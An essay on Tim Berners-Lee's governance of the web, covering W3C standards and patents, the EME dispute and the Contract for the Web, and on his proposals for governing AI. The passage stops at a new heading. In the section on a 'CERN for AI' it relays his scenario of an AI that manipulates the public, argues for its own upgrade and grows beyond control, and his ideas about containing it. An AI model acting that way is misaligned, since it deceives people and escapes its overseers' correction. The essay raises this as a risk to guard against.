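# Tim Berners-Lee's model of web governance and its lessons for governing AI

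## How did Berners-Lee keep the web free, and who sets its rules?

Tim Berners-Lee, a British computer scientist, invented the World Wide Web, the system of linked pages viewed in a browser. He proposed it in 1989 while working as a software engineer at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva funded by its member states. CERN gave the web's software away in 1993. In 1994 Berners-Lee founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the membership body that sets the web's technical standards, and he later co-founded the World Wide Web Foundation, a campaigning charity. He now draws on this record when he argues about who should govern artificial intelligence, and he points out that AI has no equivalent body.

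The web is younger than the internet and runs on top of it. By the late 1980s the internet already connected computers around the world, but finding anything on them was hard. MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016) reports Berners-Lee's recollection that even inside CERN, it was often easier to ask people over coffee. He designed the web so that a page on one computer could link to a page on any other without its author needing permission. For that to work, every browser and every server (the computer that sends out the pages) must follow the same rules. These rules are open standards, which are published technical specifications that anyone may implement.

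### The 1993 release and the fall of Gopher

Berners-Lee thought the web had to be free. He wanted it to contain everything, which required everybody to contribute, and he did not think he could ask people to do that work and also pay for it.

On 30 April 1993 two CERN directors, Walter Hoogland and Helmut Weber, signed a short document addressed "to whom it may concern". In it, CERN gave up all its intellectual property rights in the web's code and allowed anyone to use, copy, change and redistribute it (Dinmore, 2023, *30 years of a free and open Web*). The release covered a basic browser, a basic server and a library of common code. CERN's stated purpose was to promote compatibility and common standards in networking, which *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (CERN Courier, 2019) calls an arguably modest aim in hindsight. The same article traces the decision to CERN's founding convention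 of 1953, which requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. A company with investors would have had more to give up. For the next version, in 1994, CERN switched to an open-source licence that kept the copyright with CERN but still let anyone use and modify the software freely.

A rival system, Gopher, had just run into trouble over fees. Programmers at the University of Minnesota had released it in 1991. It presented the internet as plain-text menus, was simple to install, and for its first two years was far more popular than the web. Then, in early 1993, the university announced that commercial users would have to pay for a licence, costing hundreds or thousands of dollars depending on the business. Many of those users had contributed code to Gopher and felt betrayed. The developers also had good reason to charge. Their core team never had more than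 six people, who still had to answer the university's computer help line, and in March 1993 they told users that a university with shrinking budgets could not keep spending on Gopher for nothing in return.

Berners-Lee called the fee "an act of treason" in his memoir, *Weaving the Web*, in a passage reproduced in the online computing dictionary FOLDOC's entry *gopher* (2001). He argued that once the university had reserved the right to charge, companies could not risk building on gopher, even if nobody ever paid. He wrote that "Industry dropped gopher like a hot potato."

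The figures fit that account only in part. According to Lee's *Where Have all the Gophers Gone*, Gopher traffic grew by 997 per cent in 1993, the year of the fee, and there were 6,958 known Gopher servers in April 1994. The web had a little over 500 known servers in late 1993, by CERN's count. Web traffic grew by 341,634 per cent that year, but in January it had made up only 0.002 per cent of the traffic on the internet's main American network. Gopher's use began to fall only some time after the middle of 1994. By then the web had Mosaic, a browser released in 1993 that showed pictures inside the text. Mosaic could also open Gopher menus, so users who switched could still reach Gopher. Lee thinks the fee did real damage among developers, who stopped trusting Gopher and took their improvements elsewhere, but he rejects any single cause. That seems right, because the release and Mosaic arrived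 within months of each other and no one can now separate their effects. The safer conclusion is that the fee lost Gopher the goodwill of outside programmers when it most needed them.

### Why rivals kept to one web

CERN's release left companies free to take the code and build private webs, each with its own browser and pages. Berners-Lee says the competing browser makers cooperated instead because they came to see that one web would outgrow many small ones, and that each firm would do better with a share of the large web than with a small web to itself.

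If each of *n* sites can link to every other, there are *n* × (*n* − 1) possible one-way links. For 100 sites, that is 100 × 99, or 9,900. If the same sites are split into two separate webs of 50, each web has 50 × 49, or 2,450, for a total of 4,900. The split removes more than half of the possible links without removing any sites. With ten webs of ten sites, only 900 possible links remain.

A dominant firm has less incentive to join a shared web. Suppose one company's web has 80 sites and another's has 20. If the two merge, a site on the small web goes from reaching 19 others to reaching 99, while a site on the large web goes from 79 to 99. This calculation overstates the gain for both because it treats every possible link as equally valuable. The smaller company should be eager to merge, but the larger one may prefer to wait for its rival to give up. History supports some of this reasoning.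 Netscape, and then Microsoft, added their own features to HTML, the language of web pages. Lee counts both as breaks from the common standard, though they came after the web had enough momentum to survive them. Companies that shared an interest in one web still needed somewhere to agree on its standards.

### How a draft becomes a standard

W3C's members are organisations. It had 335 of them in January 2026 and a staff of about 50, according to W3C's *Who we are*. Fees depend on a member's revenue, type and location. W3C's *Membership Fees* for April 2026 gives examples: a small Indian company pays $1,905 a year, an American non-profit $7,900 and a large French company €59,500. Membership fees cover well over half of W3C's operating costs. Individuals have no membership class of their own, but a group's chair can bring them in as "invited experts".

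W3C describes itself as a multi-stakeholder community. In multi-stakeholder governance, companies, engineers, civil society and governments make the rules together, and no single group is in charge. W3C fits this description imperfectly, since organisations that can afford to send staff provide most of its money and hold most of its seats. But each member has one vote regardless of what it pays, and the Process Document (W3C, 2023) lets anyone, member or not, formally object to a decision.

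A standard begins with interest in a topic. W3C's staff, called the Team, draft a charter setting out what a new working group will do, and the members review it for at least 28 days. If W3C approves the charter, the group starts writing. It publishes a First Public Working Draft and then as many revised drafts as it needs, and it must reply to substantive comments, including those from the public.

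When the group thinks the text is complete, it asks to move to the Candidate Recommendation stage, which tests whether the specification works. The Team looks for independent products that implement each feature and work with one another. It also considers whether people other than those who wrote the specification built them, and whether the public can use them. The members review the text at this stage too. Until August 2025 they did so at a later stage, the Proposed Recommendation, which W3C (2025) abolished to save administrative steps. If the specification passes, W3C publishes it as a W3C Recommendation, its name for a finished standard.

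A W3C Recommendation is a standard that W3C recommends for wide use but cannot force anyone to adopt. A browser maker that ignores one breaks no rule, although some pages may not work for its users. A specification that no one is willing to build will also struggle to become a Recommendation. Browser makers therefore have a good deal of influence that the voting rules don't give them.

Groups are supposed to decide by consensus, which W3C defines as support from a substantial number of participants with no sustained objection from anybody. Participants may abstain, so consensus doesn't require unanimity. Under the Process Document, groups should prefer the proposal with the weakest objections over one that a large majority likes and a few people strongly oppose. Still, a lone dissenter has no veto, because the chair can record a decision and move on once the chair believes that the group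 has properly considered the dissenters' concerns. Groups vote only as a last resort, and each organisation gets one vote.

A dissenter who will not accept the result can file a Formal Objection, which must give reasons and should propose a change that would settle the matter. The Team then has up to 90 days to find a compromise. If it fails, a higher authority either overrules the objection, and the decision stands, or upholds it, and the responsible group must address the problem. Until 2023 that authority was Berners-Lee, W3C's unelected Director.

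### Keeping patents out

CERN could give away only its own rights. Anyone else who owned a patent on a technique used in a web standard could still demand payment from every company that used it. A vendor soon asked for royalties on technology in P3P, a W3C project to let websites state their privacy policies in a form that browsers could read. In Computerworld's *W3C seeks royalty-free standards*, Daniel Weitzner, then a W3C official, said that this discouraged many people from working on the project "if the money was going to go to just one company".

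In a draft policy of August 2001, W3C initially proposed to allow standards that included patented technology if the owner licensed it on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, which could include a fee. Many free software developers objected. Because anyone may copy and pass on their programs, no seller could count the copies and pay for each, so even a small fee would have amounted to a ban for them. W3C gave way, and Internet News' *The Royalty-Frees Have It at W3C* described a later draft that would allow only royalty-free Recommendations, meaning standards that anyone can use without paying fees to holders of patents or other rights.

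That became the rule in the final policy of February 2004. W3C (2004) will not approve a Recommendation if it knows of an essential patent claim that is not available royalty-free. A claim is essential if a company cannot implement the standard without infringing it. Those who take part in the working group must license their essential claims, and W3C (2003) lists them as members, staff, invited experts and members of the public. Paying W3C's dues does not by itself oblige a company to license anything.

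Suppose that a company joins a group writing a video standard and owns a patent on a method that the draft requires. It has a limited time (90 days from the first public draft, according to Internet News' *W3C Publishes Patent Policy Draft*) to name that patent and exclude it from the free licence. If it does nothing, it must license the patent free of charge to those who implement the standard. If it excludes the patent, W3C convenes a special group, which can challenge the patent's validity, tell the engineers to design around it, drop the feature or end the work. The company keeps its patent, but the standard will probably leave out its method.

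Patent owners who stay out of the working group make no such promise. W3C asks outsiders who propose changes to a specification for a royalty-free commitment, and requires one if the change adds a feature. But a patent owner who neither joins the group nor proposes changes can still demand royalties later. The policy prevents companies in the group from writing a standard together and then charging everyone else for it.

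### The dispute over copy protection

In 2013 W3C took on Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which tested these arrangements harder than any patent had. EME is an interface that lets a web page use copy-protection software in the browser to play encrypted video. Film studios and streaming services wanted such protection, but many people who had worked for an open web did not, partly because in the United States and elsewhere it can be illegal to break copy protection even for a lawful purpose, such as looking for security flaws.

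The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group and at that time a W3C member, first objected and then offered a compromise under which W3C could standardise EME if members signed a covenant not to use those laws against people doing legitimate work such as security research. W3C let the project continue without the covenant. When the specification came up for approval in 2017, dozens of members objected, including the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a blockchain network. In *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation*, Pitts (2017) explained that the foundation objected partly because its developers do security research. Other objectors worried about access for disabled people, archiving, and newcomers trying to enter the browser market.

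Berners-Lee decided the matter as Director, and W3C announced on 6 July 2017 that it would publish EME as a Recommendation. He found that the specification already dealt with some of the objections, and asked the working group to make this clearer in the text. He overruled other objections. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* gives as the main reason that EME offered users a better experience than the existing alternatives. Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a Recommendation or Web Standard* quotes his blunter, practical argument from February that without W3C's approval "the browser vendors would just make it outside W3C". He had good grounds for thinking so, since Chrome, Internet Explorer, Safari, Firefox and Edge had all implemented EME by 2016.

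EFF appealed to the members, the first such appeal in W3C's history. It argued that W3C had never put the covenant to its members, so the Director should not have overruled so many objections. But W3C had earlier said that the work continued only after an "overwhelming majority of participants" had rejected the covenant. Members voted on the appeal in September, and 58.4 per cent supported publication. W3C published the standard and EFF resigned. In its letter, EFF complained that the largest corporate members and the leadership had been committed to the project despite strong discontent among members and staff.

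Berners-Lee formally had the final word, subject to a members' vote, which went his way. In practice, he could only approve or reject what the browser makers had already built, and they would have kept using it either way. His argument does not refute EFF's best point, because EFF's plan did not depend on W3C stopping EME. EFF wanted W3C to withhold its staff, patent protection and good name until the companies accepted the covenant. W3C never made them choose, so how much they would have conceded for those things is unknown. The episode also shows a limit of the "one web" argument. Browser makers had good reason to agree on a single way of playing protected video, since that kept the web from splitting. The covenant would have restrained them without making their products more compatible, so their shared interest in compatibility gave them no reason to sign it.

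### After the Director

No single person can now decide such a dispute. W3C became an independent non-profit in January 2023. For the previous 28 years it was not a legal entity, and four host institutions carried its legal and financial responsibilities. A board of directors now has ultimate authority over its strategy. Berners-Lee, as emeritus director, may attend board meetings but cannot vote.

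Berners-Lee's power over Formal Objections went to a new body, the W3C Council. W3C (2023) announced that the Council would combine the chief executive with two existing groups, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. The W3C membership elects most of the members of these groups. The rules in force from November 2023 list only the two groups, not the chief executive. A new Council forms for each dispute. Its members deliberate in private and can vote to dismiss a colleague whose participation would compromise the decision. If they cannot agree, a simple majority decides. After every decision, they must publish their reasons, any minority opinion and the names of those who took part.

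The members can still overturn the result. Under the 2023 rules, any member's representative has three weeks to appeal. If 5 per cent of the members, or 17 of 335, back the appeal within a week of its announcement, all members vote on it. The 2025 revision made it harder for an appeal to succeed when few members vote.

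## What did the Magna Carta and the Contract for the Web ask for, and what came of them?

W3C's standards specify how browsers and websites exchange pages, but not what a company may do with the data it collects or whether a spy agency may copy traffic from a cable. A social network can follow every W3C Recommendation and still build a profile of each user, and a government can order phone companies to switch off the internet without violating any W3C standard. Even under P3P, W3C's project on privacy policies, a site with a bad policy could comply by stating it accurately.

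Berners-Lee came to think that the web needed social rules as well. He explained this change of mind in a 2019 speech, transcribed in the Internet Governance Forum's *Launch Of The Contract For The Web* (2019). He recalled that people in the early years commonly assumed the web would become positive and collaborative on its own. He told of a former CERN colleague who used the web to work out what was wrong with his son after doctors had misdiagnosed him. He also described how discredited research linking a vaccine to autism spread online, partly through networks of accounts posing as real people, and vaccination rates fell. Both stories depended on the same open pages and links, and it is hard to see what change to the standards would have allowed the first and stopped the second. Berners-Lee said he had once believed that more access should be the goal, but he now wanted to "rethink laws,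 regulations and technology design, and human behavior", which no single party could do alone.

### The 2014 call for a Magna Carta

Berners-Lee made his first attempt at such rules in March 2014, 25 years after he proposed the web. The year before, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had disclosed how extensively American and British agencies were monitoring people online. Berners-Lee called for an online "Magna Carta", named after the charter of 1215 that limited the English king's power. "We need a global constitution – a bill of rights," he told Kiss (2014) in the Guardian interview *An Online Magna Carta*.

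Berners-Lee named privacy, free speech and "responsible anonymity" as principles to explore. He also wanted to revisit copyright law and end the US Commerce Department's formal link to the main database of internet domain names. He expected regulation to vary by region, but hoped a shared document could set an international standard for the values of the open web.

Berners-Lee left the principles undefined, and "responsible anonymity" drew immediate criticism. A commenter on Techdirt's *On The Web's 25th Anniversary, Berners-Lee Calls For A Bill of Rights* objected that if someone can unmask irresponsible users, nobody is anonymous. Others asked how he could propose a bill of rights while supporting copy protection in browsers.

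A campaign called Web We Want took up the idea. Its supporters in each country were to draft a bill of rights for internet users and propose it to their government. The best-known text of this kind is Brazil's *Marco Civil da Internet*, a law on users' rights signed in April 2014. Berners-Lee publicly supported the bill, but Brazil had begun consulting the public on it in 2009, so the campaign can at most have helped it through its last weeks. In July 2015 a committee of Italy's Chamber of Deputies adopted a Declaration of Internet Rights. It came after the call and resembles what the campaign wanted, but it is not law. The resemblance is weak evidence that the campaign influenced it, because the Snowden disclosures had prompted many people to write such texts.

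Some technology lawyers thought the whole approach was mistaken. *A Magna Carta for the Web?* (2014), published by Britain's Society for Computers and Law, argued that rights to privacy and information should not be limited to the internet. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights already protects expression "through any media and regardless of frontiers". Treating the internet as a special place could also lead governments to write special rules for it, and recent history suggested that these would be stricter than the rules elsewhere.

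The first half of this objection is right about principles, but a government cannot tell from a general right to free expression how cheap mobile data should be, nor can a company tell in what format to hand over a user's data. Someone has to work out such details for each medium. Berners-Lee's next project did this while accepting much of the lawyers' point. Its drafters presented their text as an application of existing human rights law and listed the relevant articles in an annex. The worry about stricter special rules remains, and a charter with no legal force could do little about it.

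### Who wrote the Contract for the Web

In November 2018, at a technology conference in Lisbon, Berners-Lee announced nine principles and invited governments, companies and citizens to turn them into a detailed Contract for the Web. His charity, the Web Foundation, led the work. Google, Facebook and the French government supported the principles from the start, according to *Google and Facebook Join Tim Berners-Lee's 'Contract for the Web'* (Meyer, 2018). The German government signed soon afterwards and promised to follow them.

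More than 80 of the organisations that had signed the principles then negotiated the full text over ten months, with comments from over 600 people. According to the Contract for the Web website, the process was guided by a core group of two governments (France and Germany), three companies (Google, Microsoft and Pango, which makes privacy software) and five civil-society groups, including the Web Foundation and Wikimedia. In the working groups that wrote the clauses, half the members came from civil society, 35 per cent from companies and 15 per cent from governments. This multistakeholder governance was more balanced than W3C's, at least on paper, though governments had a small share of the seats given how much they were being asked to do.

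The finished Contract for the Web (2019) gives three principles to each party:

- Governments will make sure everyone can connect to the internet, keep all of it available all of the time, and respect people's privacy and data rights.
- Companies will make the internet affordable and accessible, respect privacy and personal data, and develop technologies that "support the best in humanity and challenge the worst".
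- Citizens will create and collaborate on the web, build communities that respect civil discourse and human dignity, and fight for the web.

The Contract sets out 76 clauses under these principles. More than 160 organisations backed it at its launch in November 2019, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (Web Foundation, *Launching the Contract for the Web*, 2019). Germany, France and Ghana had signed the founding principles, a smaller commitment than endorsing all the clauses. In a post a month later, the campaign counted over 1,100 organisations as backers but named only one government, Ghana's (Contract for the Web, 2019).

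The Contract was not legally binding, so its force depended on whether outsiders could tell when a signatory had broken it. This is much easier to tell for some clauses than for others. One of the most precise commits governments to a goal for 2025 under which "1GB of mobile data costs no more than 2% of average monthly income". Anyone who knows the price of data and the average income can check whether a country meets this target. Where average income is $200 a month, for example, a gigabyte can cost at most $4. Because the target uses an average, a country can meet it while poorer people pay a larger share of their income. Someone in the same country who earns $80 a month would spend 5 per cent of it on a $4 gigabyte.

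A clause on privacy, by comparison, commits companies to "promoting innovative business models that strengthen data rights". A company could comply by sponsoring a conference on such models without changing its own.

### The targets for 2025

Sharpe (2019), in *What's next in our fight for the #WebWeWant*, credits the price target to the Alliance for Affordable Internet, an initiative of the Web Foundation, and notes that the United Nations had adopted it. The target therefore existed before the Contract, and governments had a reason to pursue it independently of the Contract.

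Most poorer countries seem to have missed the Contract's price target. TVBEurope reported that, in 2025 figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, prices were falling but mobile data remained unaffordable in around 60 per cent of low- and middle-income countries. The comparison is approximate because ITU prices a standard monthly basket of data rather than the Contract's single gigabyte. Even so, an ITU study of 2024 prices, *Measuring digital development* (2025), found that a growing number of countries met the UN's own 2 per cent target for entry-level broadband.

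The skills target is harder to judge. By 2025, at least 70 per cent of adults and of young people over ten were to have skills in information and communication technology, but the clause does not define those skills. ITU found that most internet users had basic skills, and that more advanced ones, such as staying safe online, were developing more slowly. The target, however, also covered people who were offline. About 74 per cent of the world's population was online in 2025, so about 95 per cent of internet users would need the skills for 70 per cent of everyone to have them (70 ÷ 74 = 0.95). The required share is somewhat lower because the target leaves out young children, but "most" probably falls well short of it.

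Internet access grew a great deal after the Contract's launch in 2019, but no faster than before. At the launch, Berners-Lee said that 46 per cent of people could not get online. By November 2026, ITU (2026) estimated that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world, were using the internet and 2 billion were not. The online share rose from just over 20 per cent in 2009 to about 54 per cent in 2019, or 3.4 percentage points a year. From 2019 to 2026 it rose by 22 points, or 3.1 a year. Growth tends to slow as the people still offline become harder to reach, so the Contract may have had some small effect, but there is no sign of one in these figures.

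### More shutdowns

The heading of the second principle sets an absolute goal of keeping all of the internet available all of the time, but the clauses beneath it are milder. Governments are asked to "minimize" the disruptions they cause and to interfere only in ways consistent with human rights law.

Access Now, a digital-rights group that backed the Contract, works with a coalition of other organisations to count deliberate internet shutdowns, including blocks on single platforms as well as full blackouts. Its report *When repression meets resistance* lists 289 shutdowns in 2023, 304 in 2024 and a record 313 in 2025, and describes a steady increase since 2020. Some of the rise may come from better detection, as the coalition grew from just over 220 organisations in 2020 to more than 366 in 2026. Even so, the 2025 shutdowns took place in 52 countries, about a quarter of all countries. The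 Contract's organisers had said they would know they had succeeded when governments and companies that rejected its principles were "true outliers".

*Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) counts 95 shutdowns in Myanmar and 65 in India in 2025, together over half of that year's total. Neither country's government signed the Contract's founding principles. The three governments that did, Germany, France and Ghana, do not appear on the 2025 list, but their absence is little evidence of the Contract's effect, because governments with no plans to cut off the internet can sign such a promise without giving anything up. Signing also did not stop France from blocking TikTok in its Pacific territory of New Caledonia during riots in May 2024.

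### Nobody kept score

Sharpe, then the Web Foundation's policy director, wrote at the launch that endorsers who failed to make serious progress would be removed. But the Wikimedia Foundation, which had helped write the Contract and supported its clauses, told Telecoms Tech News (2019) that it had not signed because it still had questions about how anyone would enforce the Contract.

The campaign promised an accountability framework for 2020. That October, the Web Foundation's *Turning Words into Action* (2020) set out a five-year plan for an online portal where endorsers would assess their own progress and post evidence, and where the public could compare them. The following month, the Contract for the Web (2020) told supporters that anyone would be able to see how companies like Facebook, Google, Amazon and Twitter "stack up against each other". The portal would have been a weak test because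 the companies would have assessed themselves, but it would still have given journalists and campaigners something to dispute.

There is no sign that the portal ever opened. A July 2026 page list on the Contract for the Web website includes no portal, scores or results. The site's supporters page still lists Meta and X under their old names, Facebook and Twitter, alongside hundreds of small organisations such as Fat Birder and Find a Fishing Boat. The foundation may have questioned some signatories in private, but there is no public record that it ever scored or removed one.

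The Contract's first-anniversary review (Contract for the Web, 2020) highlighted four projects by endorsers instead of giving scores. One was Access Now's coalition against internet shutdowns, which had started in 2016, three years before the Contract existed. Another, a University of Toronto lab's digital inclusion campaign, is more plausibly a result of the Contract, since the lab had used it as a framework for its work.

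The Contract's clearest result was a series of workshops called the Tech Policy Design Lab. Dhrodia (2021), in *Tech Policy Design Lab pilot*, introduced the first, on the online abuse of women, as part of the Contract. The workshops brought together 120 experts from over 35 countries, who designed product features around the experiences of five imagined women in public life. In July 2021 Facebook, Google, TikTok and Twitter made commitments on the problem, and the Web Foundation (2021) said it would report on their progress every year. Quartz noted that the companies were shown 11 prototype features but did not commit to building any particular one. The Contract's website lists later workshops on deceptive design (interfaces that steer users into choices they did not intend), but no annual report on the 2021 pledges. The foundation may have published one elsewhere.

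### The case for including the companies

Many critics thought Google and Facebook should never have been involved. Matthew Butterick, an American typographer and programmer, wrote that Berners-Lee "still seems to think Big Tech can do no wrong", in a post quoted in Initial Charge's *Facebook, Google, and a 'Contract for the Web'*. Butterick's claim was unfair, because Berners-Lee had said days before the 2018 launch that the technology giants might need to be broken up.

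Two articles in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, made a more careful complaint. The one in the British edition questioned whether the two companies really wanted reform, and objected that the Contract did nothing about their power over what people see. The one for Australian readers added that the drafters had treated governments as the main threat to an open web, and had prescribed no measures against platforms that misuse their power. That last claim is overstated. The Contract asks governments to enforce competition law and promote open standards so that small firms have a fair chance. It also asks companies to let users take their personal data away in reusable formats, and to promote interoperability so that rival services can work together. Both would make it easier to leave a dominant platform, but these clauses set no deadline or minimum, so each company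 could decide how far to go.

Berners-Lee defended the companies' presence on practical grounds. "We're not expecting anyone to do it out of altruism," he said in 2018. "We're expecting them to do it out of collaboration." Adrian Lovett, then the Web Foundation's chief executive, answered the charge that the project was merely "happy-clappy" by telling Business Insider that the principles were only a first stage. He said the UN or the G7 group of rich countries might later adopt something based on them, and an annual report might assess signatories' progress.

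Berners-Lee's argument works for some clauses and fails for others. Companies that sell advertising gain from having more people online, so he could reasonably expect their help with access. Collecting less data would cost them money. The European Union's privacy law was already forcing them to change on that point, as Meyer observed, and it carried penalties. A browser maker that ignores a common W3C standard risks shipping a product on which some pages fail, whereas a company that ignored the Contract lost nothing. Lovett's annual report would at least have embarrassed such companies. Without it, companies got the credit for signing and took on very little risk.

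### The foundation closes

Berners-Lee and his co-founder Rosemary Leith announced on 27 September 2024 that the Web Foundation would close at the end of that month. The reasons in their letter amounted partly to success and partly to a change of mind (Web Foundation, 2024). They wrote that when they started in 2009, just over 20 per cent of the world had access to the web and no other significant organisation was working on its social side. By 2024, they said, nearly 70 per cent were online and many excellent groups were defending users' rights.

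But the threats had grown too, and Berners-Lee and Leith blamed the dominant business model of social media, which had turned users' data into a commodity and concentrated power in ways contrary to his original vision. They had concluded that the highest priority was to give individuals back control of their data, so Berners-Lee would concentrate on Solid, his open standard for keeping personal data in a store that the user controls. After two attempts at social rules, he was returning to technical standards. The foundation closed with a year left in its five-year plan for the Contract, so it no longer existed when the 2025 targets it had promised to check fell due.

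## Who does Berners-Lee say should govern AI?

Berners-Lee's proposals for AI go well beyond Solid, which addresses only the control of personal data. In recent articles and interviews he has called for government regulation, a CERN-like body for AI research and safety, and duties for AI assistants modelled on those of doctors and lawyers. He has also complained that AI has no standards consortium like W3C. He has not combined these ideas into one plan, and some are much vaguer than others.

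Berners-Lee sets out his aim for AI in his 2025 memoir, *This Is for Everyone*. *Sir Tim Berners-Lee writes about Ditchley in his new memoir* (Ditchley Foundation, 2025) describes a scene in the book from 2022, in which technologists, strategists and politicians met at an English country house to discuss what the launch of ChatGPT would mean. In passages quoted in Dowbor's review *This is for everyone* (2026), Berners-Lee predicts a decentralised web that will "put AI to good and not ill use", and writes that there is "still time to build machines that serve the human". He does not say in either passage who should have power over AI companies, but he comes closer to answering that in his articles and interviews.

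### A consortium for AI

In November 2025 an interviewer asked Berners-Lee how he had persuaded rival browser makers to accept common standards. He gave his "one web" argument, that many little webs would each have died. When asked whether he could make that argument today, he replied that people would wonder whether it could work for AI and pointed out that "There is no World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for AI" (The Verge's *Sir Tim Berners-Lee doesn't think AI will destroy the web*). In June 2026 he told the news agency AFP that AI's pioneers were missing the "benefit from the collaboration" that such a body would bring, according to New Vision's *Tim Berners-Lee calls for AI to preserve 'original values' of web* (2026).

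Berners-Lee has not said what the consortium would standardise, who would convene it or which companies it would need. If it copied W3C, its members would write specifications by consensus and nobody would have to adopt them.

Berners-Lee came closest to proposing an agenda when The Verge asked him about crawlers, the programs that AI companies use to copy web pages for training. A website can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary. Berners-Lee said engineers could certainly design something stronger. Existing web formats can attach machine-readable rules to data, and HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request pages, already has an error code for "payment required". A crawler could request an article, receive a price, and then either pay or leave. The site would still need a way to recognise crawlers that pose as ordinary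 readers. Cloudflare, a company that delivers pages for many websites, already blocks AI crawlers for its customers, but Berners-Lee does not think it is good for the web to depend on any centralised monopoly. He also said he could not say whether anybody would use the system he had described.

Earlier in the same interview, Berners-Lee remarked that AI had no W3C. The interviewer then asked if he could get the heads of the AI companies into a room and persuade them to behave, on the grounds that AI would grow bigger if they worked together or constrained what it could do. "It's really hard," Berners-Lee said. "I don't see it happening."

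That question conflated cooperation with restraint, and the web's history offers more hope for cooperation. Berners-Lee recalled in Barcelona in March 2026 that Netscape and Microsoft accepted shared standards even while competing for the browser market (Nextgov's *The man who built the web wants to fix it*, 2026). AI companies might agree on how their agents (AI systems that take actions for a user, such as browsing or buying) exchange data. They have less incentive to accept a limit on how capable a model may become, because it would not bring them a larger market.

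### A CERN for AI

In a Guardian article of September 2025, *Why I gave the world wide web away for free*, Berners-Lee (2025) argued that the world needs "a Cern-like not-for-profit body driving forward international AI research". CERN, then his employer, had let him give the web away, and he found it hard to imagine a big technology company sharing it for no commercial reward. CERN is also a laboratory that many countries share. He recalled that governments created it after the Second World War because they saw a scientific turning point that called for international collaboration.

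The body's task changes from one statement to the next. In the Guardian article it is research in general. In a piece for his publisher, *Tim Berners-Lee on why we shouldn't be afraid of AI*, he describes an institution for AI safety, "a neutral ground" where leading researchers would build guardrails and keep the goals of powerful systems aligned with humanity's. By January 2026 he was more ambitious, telling the Guardian that top scientists should "see whether they can make a super intelligence" and, if they succeed, contain it so that it cannot persuade people to let it run the world. PC Gamer's *'We can fix the internet' says Tim Berners-Lee* quotes the interview and notes the irony that he wants to decentralise the web but control AI much more closely.

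A safety institute could study models that companies have already built, if the companies gave it access. A laboratory trying to build a superintelligence would compete with those companies and need staff and computers to match theirs. In The Verge, Berners-Lee described a single international laboratory that would develop AI and build "containers around it", but he did not say how it would keep up with the companies.

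Berners-Lee tells his publisher's readers that he wants AI contained because an AI that runs a company's public relations could learn to manipulate the public. As chief executive, it could choose goals that are bad for people, argue for its own upgrade, and grow more intelligent until nobody could control it. He thinks containment requires global collaboration and cannot come from an arms race between companies or nations. He does not explain how the AI would be contained. Sealing off the computers would not be enough, because researchers studying the system would still have to read what it writes and could be persuaded by it.

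Berners-Lee told The Verge that "a government-funded or philanthropically funded non-profit" could invite those in the industry who have expressed concern, and he named Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He did not choose between the two kinds of funding, although they would make the non-profit answerable to very different people. He also gives it no authority over anyone outside it. It could contain its own superintelligence while an outside company released another, and he expects "a very tough job" getting most of the companies to slow down.

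By January 2026 he sounded gloomier still. He told the Guardian that "the horse is bolting" and that the world was "very, very far from a Cern for AI", in remarks reproduced in the spitevillage blog post *'It's not too late to fix it', Tim Berners-Lee*. He said companies were each making their own systems smarter without looking at one another's work, and he could not see how the scientific community would get to examine AI and decide whether it was safe.

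CERN's two roles are also in tension. In 1993 it let anyone use the web's code for any purpose, but a laboratory that held a dangerous superintelligence would have to keep at least that system to itself. It could still publish its safety methods or share medicines the system helped discover, but Berners-Lee has not said what it would release.

Hassabis has meanwhile proposed a different plan, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He wants a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate their own industry. It would vet the most advanced models before release and could slow the industry down. Hassabis may well want a CERN for AI too, but his standards body, unlike Berners-Lee's laboratory, would have power over competing companies' products. It would also answer more to American industry and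 government than to the world.

### An assistant that works for its user

Berners-Lee has thought longest about AI assistants. His *Charlie works for Bob* (2017) is a short imagined conversation in which Bob, fed up with Siri and Alexa because they work for other people, gets an assistant called Charlie. Charlie plans his exercise, sifts offers for his art, and buys a small stake in a start-up, mainly to give Bob something in common with his mother-in-law. When Bob asks whom it works for, Charlie replies, "Legally, ethically and algorithmically, I work for you, Bob." Bob therefore trusts Charlie with his financial, health and social data. Having all of it makes Charlie more useful, and Bob trusts it more.

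Berners-Lee looks to the professions for a legal model. Doctors take a form of the Hippocratic Oath and lawyers must put their clients first, so *Beneficent Apps* (Berners-Lee, 2018) suggested that anyone drafting rules for software could borrow from the laws that already govern these professions. The idea came to him after Quicken, the program he used for his taxes, finished them one day and asked if he would like to buy some insurance. He stopped trusting it to act for him. In the Guardian in 2025, he described Charlie as "bound by law, regulation and codes of conduct", like a doctor or a lawyer, and asked why AI could not adopt the same frameworks.

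Suppose Bob asks for the cheapest direct flight. One ticket costs $300 and earns the assistant's maker nothing, while another costs $340 and earns the maker a $30 commission. A duty to put Bob first would require the assistant to offer the $300 ticket, and an inspector with the records could check that it did. Compliance would be harder to check for restaurant recommendations, an example Berners-Lee uses himself. Nobody can prove which restaurant is best for Bob, so when the choice is close, a maker could favour restaurants that pay it. He admits that developers can easily count clicks and advertising revenue but struggle to measure how useful they have been to a user. A regulator would also find usefulness hard to measure.

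Berners-Lee leaves open whether the duty would fall on the program or on the people who develop it. A doctor who betrays a patient can lose the right to practise. For an AI company, someone would have to decide what the penalty could be and who would hear the complaint.

Loyalty to one person can also harm someone else. For Bob's dinner party, the imagined Charlie wants to recreate a dish whose recipe the chef has never published, so it trains on the chef's dozen books and works out how he would probably cook it. The story includes no payment to the chef. Yet in September 2025 Berners-Lee said that people whose copyrighted work an AI uses "should get some revenue back somehow or another" (PBS's *He Invented the World Wide Web*, 2025). He wants AI to be "Beneficent for you the individual, and for us the human race", and a code of conduct would have to say what happens when the two conflict.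 He admires lawyers' loyalty to their clients, but lawyers also have duties to the courts.

### Charlie as a product

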